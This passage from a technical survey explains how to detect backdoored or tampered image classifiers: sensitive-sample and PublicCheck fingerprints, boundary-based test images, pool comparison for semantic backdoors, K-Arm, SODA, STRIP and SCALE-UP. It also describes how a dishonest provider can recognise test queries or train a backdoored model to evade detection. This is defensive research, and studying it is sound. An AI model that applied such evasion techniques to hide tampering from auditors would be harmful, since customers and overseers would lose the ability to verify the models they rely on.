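The owner therefore generates a large pool of sensitive samples, 500 in the later paper, and picks a few that activate as many different neurons as possible between them. Finding the best set is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is too slow to solve exactly for large pools, so He and colleagues use a greedy method:

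1. List the neurons that each image in the pool activates.
2. Choose the image that activates the most neurons not yet on the covered list.
3. Add its neurons to the covered list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the set has the required size.

Suppose the images chosen so far cover eight neurons, and three candidate images would add four, eight and three new ones. The algorithm picks the one that adds eight. In one example with the face recogniser, ten chosen images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Changing the outgoing weights of the other 800 neurons would not have affected the answer for any of the ten images.

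Choosing images for coverage helps most when very few images are used. Two images chosen this way detected the traffic-sign model poisoned so that stop signs could be misclassified as any other sign in more than 99.9% of trials. Two randomly chosen sensitive samples detected it in 92.9% of trials, and two ordinary images in 10.6%.

### Results by attack and output format

The trojan test used VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recogniser, with a trojan that sent every triggered face to the attacker's class. The stop-sign tests used GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs, and the compression test stored the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier in 8 bits instead of 32. The table gives the share of trials in which the tampering went unnoticed, when the service returned only top-1 labels:

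| Tampering | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images | 8 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan, VGG-Face | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs to any other sign, GTSRB | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs to "100 km/h", GTSRB | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression, CIFAR-10 | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

For the trojan this means 99.8% detection from two images and 100% from three. Compression is the hardest case, and it determines the paper's general claim of over 99.95% detection with fewer than ten images. (Another table in the same paper gives 18 images as the number needed to get the miss rate for compression down to 0.1%, so the two tables don't agree.)

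He and colleagues repeated each test 10,000 times, but they seem to have used different images with the same tampered model. If so, the 100% detection rate measures how reliably three images expose that one trojan, which had already changed many of the model's answers to ordinary images. An owner can't infer from it how often three images would expose a different trojan.

*VerIDeep* also reports how detection depends on what the service returns. These are the detection rates for a single image:

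| Service returns | Trojan | Stop to any other sign | Stop to "100 km/h" | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 label | 94.1% | 87.7% | 97.9% | 50.3% |
| Top three labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top probability, two decimals | 99.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 49.8% |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 99.8% | 88.8% | 100% | 54.1% |
| All probabilities, two decimals | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 71.2% |

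A ranked list of three labels was at least as good as rounded probabilities in every test. Rounding turns many small probabilities into zeros, but a ranking still shows when the second and third classes have changed places. The 49.8% in the compression column is odd because a label together with its probability can't reveal less than the label alone. The figure must come from comparing the probability without the label, so an owner should compare both the label and the probability.

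He and colleagues also tested changes that had no purpose, adding random noise to some of the weights of a one-layer network that recognises 40 people. They detected more than 95% of the changes when the noise affected 1% of the weights.

### PublicCheck

Making sensitive samples requires the model's weights, which customers of a service don't have. *Michscan* (2025), which checks a network by analysing the power its hardware draws, criticises test-image methods because users can apply the images but depend on a cooperative owner to generate them. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make test images without the weights, using only the model's answers and a modest sample of data like its training data. A verification server that all parties trust makes the images and gives them to anyone who wants to check the service.

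The method uses images near a decision boundary. *TamperNN* (2019), an early paper on detecting tampering, defines this boundary as the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie for the highest probability. Tampering usually shifts the boundary a little, which changes the class the model assigns to images right next to it.

PublicCheck finds such images with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that turns the code back into an image. The server encodes a photograph and searches for the smallest change to the code that makes the intact model label the decoded image differently. If the server doesn't have access to gradients, it tries random changes and moves towards those that reduce the original class's lead. It then draws many random changes of about that smallest size, which gives images on both sides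 of the boundary.

A dishonest provider could keep the original model to answer queries that look like tests and use the tampered one for everything else. PublicCheck's images therefore have to pass for normal traffic. Changing the code alters features such as texture or colour temperature, without the noise left by changing pixels directly. The server also compares each candidate with about ten real images of the class the model assigns it to, using a measure of how different two images look to people. It discards any candidate that differs more than members of that class usually do. Each user gets fresh images and uses them once, so a provider can't pass the test just by memorising the right answers.

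Wang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and face photographs (FFHQ), which their model classified by gender. They planted three backdoors, each with a success rate above 95%: Gu and colleagues' BadNet; TrojanNN, which retrains selected neurons; and CleanLabel, whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Using two images and comparing only top-1 labels, they detected at least 93% of the backdoored digit models, about 98% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and nearly all of the face models. With five images, they detected all of them. With randomly chosen ordinary images, they detected only 10% to 20%.

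Images closer to the boundary work better but take longer to find. When Wang and colleagues used their widest spread of random changes, one image detected 30% of tampered models and nine were needed to detect them all. With the narrowest spread, one image detected 65% and five were enough to detect them all, but making a CIFAR-10 image took 7.8 seconds instead of 0.6. Variety in the starting photographs matters less. Even when they all came from one class, seven test images detected every tampered model.

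Wang and colleagues also report that PublicCheck is better than sensitive samples at detecting a compressed CIFAR-10 model, with a detection rate of 98% against 84.4% from two images. They say the conditions were the same for both methods, but this may not be so. The 84.4% is very close to the 84.7% in *VerIDeep*, where He and colleagues compressed a different network by reducing precision, whereas PublicCheck's compression tests removed connections.

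### Newer fingerprints

Research since then has concentrated on services that return only labels, and mostly on finding test images closer to a decision boundary. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) uses pairs of images on opposite sides of a boundary, so that one image's label should change whichever way the boundary moves. In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024), Bai, He and colleagues present IBSF, a method that searches for places where several boundaries meet. An image with probabilities close to one third for each of three classes can change its label in more ways than an image balanced between two.

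In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for steep boundaries, where the top logits are nearly equal and large. Tampering that raises one of two equal logits by 1% creates a gap of 0.2 when both start at 20, but only 0.02 when both start at 2. They also choose images to cover different parts of the boundary, and claim better sensitivity and efficiency than earlier label-only methods.

MiSentry, from 2024, doesn't look for boundaries at all. It trains images to get different answers from the original model and from a collection of altered copies, while keeping the model's uncertainty about each image within the range for normal photographs. (Fingerprints like these can't prove who owns a stolen model, because they are meant to break when the model changes, and *CREDIT* (2026) found MiSentry unreliable for that purpose.)

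### Servers that recognise the test

Wang and colleagues ran five tests of PublicCheck against a provider who knows how it works and has some of its images. In three of them, the provider tried to pick out test queries. To catch 90% of the test images, one attempt also had to flag about half of the ordinary ones, and trained classifiers did no better than guessing. In the other two, the provider trained the tampered model to give the right answers to test images. The model then passed more than 80% of sensitive samples, but less than 2% of new PublicCheck images.

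He and colleagues had found the opposite for sensitive samples. When their attacker retrained a poisoned traffic-sign model on sensitive samples of its own, the owner's miss rate when testing with one image fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, because the retraining moved the model even further from the original. They don't say how many images the attacker used. Wang and colleagues' attacker trained on up to 1,000 images per class, along with unaltered versions of them, which may be why it succeeded.

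The claim that a provider can't recognise PublicCheck's images has not held up well. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) retested PublicCheck along with sensitive samples, IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry, on three kinds of network and three datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They altered 270 models in six ways, including a BadNets backdoor.

They first prove that a provider can use sensitivity to detect test images. IBSF images changed their label under 45.8% of the alterations, and ordinary images under 7.1%. A provider could therefore alter the model at random and flag every query whose label changes. This would catch 45.8% of the test images and pass 92.9% of the ordinary ones, an average of about 69%. If the two rates of change differ by Δ, the best possible detector has an average of at least (1 + Δ)/2 across the two kinds of image. Test images can be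 indistinguishable from ordinary traffic only if tampering changes their labels no more often than it changes those of ordinary images.

In practice, recognition was much better than this minimum. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors that also used the model's internal response to each query, which a provider can see. The last column below shows how many queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels if the provider uses the original model to answer every query it recognises.

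| Test images | Labels changed by tampering | Test images recognised | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 1.2% (false alarms) | 221 |

An owner with an exact copy of the model needs only one changed label, rather than ten. By the same calculation, getting one still takes fewer ordinary images (42) than PublicCheck images (about 780).

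The column of changed labels also gives reason to doubt the original detection rates, even for a provider that makes no effort to hide. If 13.0% of sensitive samples change their label on average, five drawn at random would detect at most about 50% of altered models, and five PublicCheck images at most about 82%. Choosing the images for neuron coverage might improve the result for sensitive samples. Both sets of figures may be correct, because Hoque and colleagues used different models and alterations from the original ones. But an owner can't assume that five images will give a 100% detection rate on a new model.

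The provider's advantage depends on knowing which method the owner uses. Detectors that Hoque and colleagues trained on the other four methods recognised only 54% of PublicCheck's images. In the worst mismatch, with a detector trained only on MiSentry, the owner needed 66 PublicCheck queries, compared with 221 queries using ordinary images. Keeping the method secret therefore helps the owner, although PublicCheck's designers intended it to work without secrecy. However, a real provider could also look at the timing of queries and the account they come from, which these detectors ignored.

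Hoque and colleagues tried to design images that are harder for the provider to recognise. Their detector still caught about 60% of them, and tampering changed the model's answers on these images hardly more often than on ordinary ones. Even if the provider recognised none of them, the owner would need 216 queries, compared with 221 using ordinary images. For an owner who suspects the provider, a few hundred ordinary images are probably the better test against the kinds of tampering in this experiment. They are less useful against a careful backdoor that changes the model's answers on very few ordinary images.

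### What "zero false positives" depends on

He and colleagues say that their method is guaranteed to raise no false alarms, because a network always gives the same output for the same input. The guarantee holds only if the owner's copy of the model is exact and the cloud's arithmetic gives the same results as the owner's. They ran their experiments on a single server, which meets both conditions. A cloud provider may move a model to a different chip or update its software at any time, and differences in rounding can then change the outputs very slightly.

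Small numerical differences between hardware hardly matter for most photographs, but they can change the labels of the best test images, which lie next to a decision boundary. An owner can protect against this by running each candidate image on several kinds of hardware and discarding those whose label changes, or by requiring a small minimum gap between the top two classes. These precautions make the test somewhat less sensitive to the smallest changes in the model. The owner's copy also has to prepare images in the same way as the service, since resizing or recompressing an upload could remove a faint alteration.

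Legitimate quantisation is a more serious problem. Eight sensitive samples detected 8-bit compression in 99.96% of trials, so they would raise an alarm almost every time a provider compressed a model with the owner's permission. The owner would then have to compress the local copy with exactly the same settings and record its outputs again. *VerIDeep* acknowledges that the method can't tell a harmless update from an attack, and that the owner must generate a new fingerprint whenever the model changes.

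Counting mismatches doesn't distinguish compression from an attack either. By the estimates at the start of this section, compression changed 3.6% of ordinary labels and the stop-sign attacks changed 5% to 6%, a gap that a different compression setting could easily close. *Semi Fragile Neural Network Watermarking* (2024) proposes test images that are highly sensitive to malicious tampering but are meant to distinguish it from accidental modification. Such images would have to be insensitive to some changes to the weights, and an attacker might be able to build a backdoor from those kinds of changes.

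If the rest of the system is unchanged, a mismatch proves that the model has changed, but not that it has a backdoor. The owner may not need to know the cause, since they can upload their intact copy again, test the new deployment, and ask the provider to explain the difference. To accuse someone of planting a backdoor, the owner would need more evidence, such as the altered weights or an image that triggers the backdoor.

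## Testing a model that the provider trained itself

An authority that orders a model while posing as a customer has no intact copy to compare it with, but it can train its own models with the same images and training procedure. Berta and colleagues use these models to test whether the delivered model differs from honestly trained models more than the honest models differ from each other. The authority also trains some models with backdoors to learn how large the difference is when a provider inserts one.

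### Backdoors without an added pattern

Berta and colleagues designed the method for semantic backdoors. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attacker can choose a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car colour, or one that only the attacker has, such as a special hat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With a semantic backdoor, every billboard carrying the advertisement would cause this error in every car that runs the model, without the attacker having to tamper with the billboards or the cars.

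The backdoors in the mystery shopping study are further from the model's ordinary task. In one CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues added pictures of fruit and vegetables to the "horse" class. CIFAR-10 has no class for fruit, so a clean model must assign a picture of an orange to one of its ten classes, and it may assign different oranges to different classes. The backdoored model classifies them as horses. The equivalent in a face recogniser is to add photographs of an outsider to an employee's class. The outsider could then get through the door without wearing special glasses.

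These backdoors barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the models classified about 94% of test images correctly, and the backdoors worked on about 90% of the images meant to trigger them.

They did have a side effect that helps an auditor. The model often assigned many kinds of images from outside the task to the class with the backdoor, including kinds it had never seen in training. An authority that doesn't know about the fruit may therefore still notice something odd about "horse".

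### From a pool of models to a verdict

The test goes as follows:

1. The authority trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 models with a semantic backdoor in one randomly chosen class. It picks the backdoor images itself, without knowing what the provider might use.
2. It chooses a set of images and runs them through the delivered model and the clean models.
3. For each image, it computes a distance between the delivered model's output and a clean model's output. The cosine distance between logits was the most reliable choice.
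4. It combines the distances for all the images into one number for each clean model.
5. It takes the median of those numbers. This is the delivered model's score.
6. It computes the same score for each model in its own pool, uses these scores to set a threshold, and treats the delivered model as backdoored if its score lies above the threshold.

The authority uses its backdoored models only to set the threshold. The delivered model's score doesn't include its distance from them. This makes sense because a model trained with fruit images in its horse class needn't resemble one trained with furniture images in its ship class.

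In step 4, Berta and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the maximum and the standard deviation, and found the standard deviation a good choice overall. This may be because a backdoor that strongly affects a few images shows more clearly in the spread of the distances than in their average. In an invented example, a backdoored model is at a distance of 0.05 from a clean one on nine images and 0.85 on the tenth. The mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. An honest model that differs by 0.13 on every image has the same mean but a standard deviation of zero.

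To set the threshold, Berta and colleagues use Youden's J:

*J* = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it passes. *J* is the sum of the two rates minus 1. A test that classifies every model correctly has a *J* of 1. Flagging every model gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as guessing, and a test worse than guessing has a negative *J*.

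Suppose four clean models score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14, and four backdoored ones score 0.13, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. The best candidates for a threshold are:

| Threshold between | Clean models passed | Backdoored models flagged | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 and 0.13 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.13 and 0.14 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 and 0.18 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

Two ranges tie here, so under Berta and colleagues' rule we use the midpoint of the higher one, which is 0.16. Choosing the higher range means risking a missed backdoor to avoid a false alarm.

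*J* gives equal weight to the two error rates, but Berta and colleagues point out that another measure could replace it. An authority about to accuse a company of sabotage would probably want a higher threshold than one deciding which providers to inspect more closely.

### Images made from the suspect model

In step 2, the authority can use ordinary images from either the training set or a separate test set. It can also use random noise or either of two kinds of images that it makes from the delivered model.

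The authority makes adversarial images by changing test photographs in ten small steps, each of which increases the model's error. It makes what Berta and colleagues call inverted images by starting from a class, such as horse, and searching for a picture that the model confidently assigns to that class although it looks nothing like a horse.

The search has two stages. In the first, the authority takes a real training image, say of a horse, and records the signals in the layer just before the logits. It then looks for a set of signals as unlike these as possible that would still make the last layer output "horse" with high confidence. The result is still a list of numbers rather than an image.

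In the second stage, the authority looks for a picture that produces those signals. It adjusts a small image-generating network until the network's output has the desired effect on the suspect model. Such a network tends to produce pictures with natural-looking shapes and textures, while adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce noise. If the model's confidence in the class is below 0.5 at the end, the authority starts again from another horse. Berta and colleagues made ten pictures per class this way. When they left out the generating network or merged the two stages, detection got worse in almost every setting.

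For the model trained with fruit images in its "horse" class, the inverted images of that class looked like fruit. Clean models didn't confidently classify these images as horses, so the distances were large.

Making these images requires the weights, because the authority has to trace how each change to a picture affects the model's internal layers. Making adversarial images normally requires the weights too. If the provider delivers only an interface to a hosted model, the authority can still use test images, training images and noise, but it may have to use probabilities instead of logits.

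### Results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

Berta and colleagues built pools of ResNet-18 models with standard training and with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainer changes each image to increase the model's error as much as possible, keeping the change to each pixel within a small limit, and trains on the changed image. Berta and colleagues used limits of 4/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range. To estimate *J*, they treated each of the 28 models in a pool in turn as the delivered model and set the threshold using the other 27.

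| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | outputs |
| Pool, adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 | weights |
| Pool, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | weights |
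| Pool, training images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | outputs |
| Pool, random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 | outputs |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 | outputs |
| SCALE-UP, best image set | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 | outputs (weights for inverted images) |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | not reported | not reported | not reported | weights |
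| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | weights |

Ordinary test photographs did at least as well as any other images in all six pools, although checking the model's accuracy on the same photographs would have found nothing. A model that has learned to label fruit as "horse" presumably also gives slightly different scores to photographs of trucks and birds, and thousands of these small differences can add up to a clear one.

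Adversarial training improved the results for test images in three of the four pools and left them unchanged in the fourth. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model. They don't explain why adversarial training helps. It may make honest models more alike by stopping them from relying on faint pixel patterns, which may vary from one training run to the next.

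The closest competitor was *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which tests whether somebody built one model from another, for example by stealing it. The method pairs each ordinary image with an adversarial version and measures the distance between a model's outputs for the two. It then compares two models by the cosine similarity between their lists of distances. Since it never compares the models' outputs directly, it works even when they have different classes. ModelDiff identified the right relationship in 91.7% of 144 pairs of related models. An auditor can make the adversarial images from its own model, so the auditor needs only outputs from the suspect model.

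SCALE-UP, which tests how stable predictions are when pixel values change, did poorly in this comparison even though Berta and colleagues gave it an advantage by using the threshold that worked best on the models they were testing.

### Why a search for small triggers fails

K-Arm's scores are close to what guessing would achieve, yet it is a strong detector of other backdoors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe how it searches for a patch that would push clean images into a given class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern *P* and a mask *M*, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and determine where the pattern covers the image *x*:

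*x*′ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *P*

The search looks for the *P* and *M* that minimise

*L*(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + *α* ‖*M*‖₁

where the first term is low when the model *f* puts the altered images in class *t*, and the second is low when the patch is small. Almost any class is reachable with a big enough patch. If one class needs only an exceptionally small patch, somebody has probably built in a shortcut.

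A model with ten classes requires 100 searches, ten for triggers that work on every image and 90 for triggers that turn one particular class into another. K-Arm runs each search briefly, then spends most of its time on those where the patch is shrinking fastest. K-Arm had the top results on more than 4,000 models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, when Shen and colleagues submitted their paper. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), still describes reconstructing the trigger as arguably the programme's most successful approach.

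The backdoor in the fruit example has no patch for K-Arm to reconstruct. K-Arm would have to cover most of a photograph of a ship to make it resemble a bowl of oranges, so the smallest patch it can find for "horse" may be no smaller than the smallest one for a clean model. Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers from what K-Arm is supposed to find. Berta and colleagues note that most backdoors on the TrojAI leaderboard used patches and none were semantic, so K-Arm's success there is little evidence that it can detect semantic backdoors.

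*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for another type of semantic backdoor. In tests on 14 backdoored models and seven clean ones, K-Arm missed half of the backdoored models and flagged three of the clean ones, giving a *J* of 0.07.

Sun and colleagues' own detector, SODA, classified all 21 models correctly. It raises the activity of individual neurons near the output and measures how much each class's score changes. If the neurons that matter for one class follow a very different pattern from those for the other classes, SODA flags a possible backdoor in that class. Sun and colleagues also tried to evade SODA by adjusting the training, but succeeded only when the model's accuracy fell below 22%.

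SODA did surprisingly badly on two of the three CIFAR-10 pools in the mystery shopping study, perhaps because of the type of backdoor. Sun and colleagues relabelled unusual members of an existing class, so that green cars, for example, became frogs. SODA assumes that each backdoor moves images from one of the model's classes, the victim class, to another. A model that classifies fruit as horses has no victim class, because fruit doesn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

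SODA also depends on one class standing out from the others. When Berta and colleagues put a different backdoor into each of the ten classes, SODA's *J* was 0.14 with standard training and 0.21 with adversarial training. Comparison with the pool gave a *J* of 1.00 with both kinds of training, for every set of images except random noise.

### Faces, dog breeds and small samples

Results were much less consistent on two other datasets: Imagewoof, which contains ImageNet photographs of dog breeds, and VGGFace2, which contains photographs of people. Berta and colleagues picked 100 identities from VGGFace2. All the models below had standard training.

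| Images used for the comparison | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

Adversarial images worked best for dogs but poorly for faces, and training images were the other way round. Berta and colleagues conclude that the method works on all four datasets, since an authority can choose whichever images suit its task. The authority can use its own pool to identify those images, but picking the best of five results on 28 models will tend to overstate how well the method works.

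Inverted images nearly failed on faces. Berta and colleagues suspect that the lack of adversarial training caused this, but say that the question needs further study. The number of classes may also matter. With ten inverted images per class, 10% of the images belong to the class with the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but only 1% do on a task with 100 classes, so the other 99% may hide the difference.

All the values of *J* come from small samples. With 28 models, a *J* of 1.00 means 28 correct verdicts, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.80. A *J* of 0.86 means 26 correct verdicts, with a lower end of 0.58. These scores differ by only two verdicts, which is too few to show that one set of images is better than another. Values below about 0.36 are not significantly better than guessing.

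The intervals also don't account for how Berta and colleagues chose their settings. They compared 100 combinations of images, distance and aggregation on four of the pools, then reported results for the distance and aggregation that did best. Tests with other types of network are a fairer check because the settings were already fixed. With test images from CIFAR-10, *J* was 1.00 for a WideResNet, 0.86 for a ConvNeXt and 1.00 for a vision transformer, so the good results on that dataset don't seem to be a fluke.

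A more serious limitation is that the tested backdoors are large. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor adds at least 2,500 CIFAR-100 images to a class with 5,000 genuine training images. On Imagenette, the class has about as many backdoor images as genuine ones. A provider who only wanted the model to recognise one special hat might need far fewer, and adding fewer images would probably change the model less. Berta and colleagues didn't vary the number of backdoor images, so their results don't show how small a backdoor the method can detect.

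### A provider that trains to avoid detection

A provider who knows about the test can try to keep its backdoored model close to a clean one. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training models to learn a backdoor while penalising them for departing from a clean model's outputs on ordinary images. The backdoor worked less reliably the more closely the outputs matched.

Test images are much less useful against such a provider, because they resemble the images on which it has matched the outputs. Inverted images worked best, because they come from whatever the delivered model has learned to put in each class, including things that don't appear in the clean data. But for the most strongly disguised models, even the inverted images of "horse" looked less like fruit.

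Berta and colleagues then tested a mix of 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models, all adversarially trained. The provider had disguised 15 of the backdoored models to varying degrees. The authority's pool of 180 models was also mixed.

| Method | *J* with a pool of 28 | *J* with a pool of 180 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool, inverted images | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Pool, test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| K-Arm (needs no pool) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

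A *J* of 0.72 means 43 correct verdicts out of 50, and 0.48 means 37. This is probably the most realistic result in the study, and it is well short of the perfect scores in the simpler tests. It also makes access to the weights more important. An authority with only outputs does as well as one that also has the weights if the provider makes no effort to hide, but with a careful provider it would have to rely on test images and would get about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

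For inverted images, using more than six times as many models raised *J* only from 0.68 to 0.72. In a separate experiment with undisguised backdoors, Berta and colleagues tried pools of between two and 40 models of each type, and adding models noticeably improved the best results only when the pools were small. The authority may not need to anticipate the disguise either, since a threshold from a pool without disguised models still worked well on most of the models disguised with inverted images.

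These figures leave out the models whose backdoors worked on fewer than 25% of the intended images. Some of those models could still be dangerous. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, a vulnerability doesn't have to work every time to be worth exploiting, and an intruder at a camera can usually try again. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may find a better disguise than theirs.

### Cost and secrecy

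Berta and colleagues estimate that training the pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. This is plausible for the milder adversarial training, where each training step requires three extra passes to find the worst alteration, so the 28 models take about 28 × 4 = 112 times the computation of one standard model. The stronger level requires ten extra passes, which would bring the total closer to 300 times. The authority also needs staff who can design and train the pool.

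The authority needs to build the pool and set the threshold only once per task, since it can reuse them for every provider it tests. But it can reuse them only as long as the task stays secret. A provider that recognises the order as a test can deliver a clean model, and the authority would then need a new dataset and a new pool.

Keeping the task secret may be difficult. An order for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model would be unlikely to pass for an ordinary business request, because that dataset is widely used in research. The authority would need images that a real customer might send and a believable reason for wanting adversarial training. Berta and colleagues expect the authority to work through subcontractors who hide its identity. They say the subcontractors must know what they are taking part in, and they advise the authority to announce publicly that it runs such tests without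 revealing which orders are tests.

Even a perfect test would cover only the model that the authority ordered. A provider might plant backdoors only in face recognisers, or only for certain customers, and deliver clean models to everyone else. Choosing an easy dataset makes detection more accurate but doesn't help catch such a provider. The authority also can't use the test on services built on the provider's private data, because it can't train a pool without that data.

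### When the provider was only careless

A large distance from the clean models shows that the provider didn't train the model as the authority did. Berta and colleagues note that a provider might have trained for fewer passes than agreed to save money, or failed to follow the instructions properly. They don't regard these alarms as entirely mistaken, since the customer has received poor work either way. But an authority that mistook carelessness for sabotage would wrongly accuse the provider of something serious.

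Their experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the same researchers trained all the models and the clean ones varied only in the random seed. A real provider may use a different software version with slightly different default settings. If that moves its honest models further from the pool, the false alarm rate will be higher than in the study.

As with alarms about single answers, most alarms about models can be false when cheating is rare. If one provider in 20 plants backdoors and the test flags 93% of backdoored models and 7% of clean ones (a *J* of 0.86), only about 41% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If the tester then ordered a second model from each flagged provider, about 90% of the providers flagged again would be cheating, assuming that errors are independent and that cheating providers put a backdoor in every model. Random variation between training runs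 would probably not cause two false alarms in a row, but a wrong software setting would, because it affects every order.

Models can also acquire flaws by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which develop when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these too, and a detector that examines a single model may not be able to tell them from deliberate backdoors. Comparison with a pool should be less vulnerable to this problem. If the shortcut comes from the training data, the authority's clean models will probably have learned it too, so it won't add much to the distance.

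An authority that has the weights can inspect the inverted images before deciding what to do. An undertrained model might produce blurred or strange images for many classes. Recognisable fruit only in the "horse" class would be much harder for the provider to explain.

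## Detecting a backdoor without a reference model

Without a reference model, an auditor can send an image and several altered versions of it, then compare the answers. A large enough alteration will usually change the answer for an image with no trigger, because that answer depends on the picture as a whole. If the image has a trigger, the answer may stay the same even when the rest of the picture becomes unrecognisable.

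### STRIP

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) superimpose other pictures on the image. In one example, the trigger is a small square in the corner of a handwritten digit and the target class is 7. They blended an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The model's answers varied from blend to blend when the 8 had no square, but were all 7 when it did.

To run the test, the auditor blends the suspicious image with *N* clean images and sends the blends to the model. If the model gives class *i* the probability *p*ᵢ for blend *n*, the entropy of that answer is

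*H*ₙ = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and the image's score is the average over all the blends:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *H*ₙ

Entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one class all the probability. It reaches its maximum, 3.32 bits for ten classes, when every class gets the same. A low score suggests a trigger. Here is an invented example with three blends:

| Blended with | No trigger (cat, dog, fox) | Entropy | Trigger for "dog" (cat, dog, fox) | Entropy |
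| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.49 | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.16 |
| Picture 2 | (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | 1.30 | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | 0.22 |
| Picture 3 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 1.50 | (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | 0.09 |
| Average | | 1.43 | | 0.16 |

The auditor needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues score clean images, assume the scores follow a normal distribution, and choose an acceptable false alarm rate. If clean images average 1.3 bits with a standard deviation of 0.3, only 1% of them should score below 1.3 − 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.60 bits. In the example, only the triggered image scores below that threshold.

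The score measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model gave a 98% probability to "cat" for one blend, "dog" for the next and "fox" for the third, the score would also be 0.16, even though the label changed every time. The test works because the model is normally uncertain about a clean picture blended with another. An auditor whose model is confident about almost everything could also check whether the labels change.

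On CIFAR-10, with the false alarm rate set to 1%, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images, whether the trigger was small or large. It did equally well on traffic signs. On digits with the square trigger it missed 1.85%, although the text of the paper gives a miss rate below 1% in every case. A false alarm rate of 1% is much lower than the 9.6% estimated for Fides on CIFAR-10. Even so, if one request in 1,000 carries a trigger, only about 9% of the alarms will be real.

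### SCALE-UP

STRIP needs the model's probabilities. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, need only labels. They multiply every pixel value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cut off anything above the maximum brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.6 in the first copy and 1 in all the others. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

SPC(*x*) = (number of copies with the same label as *x*) / (number of copies)

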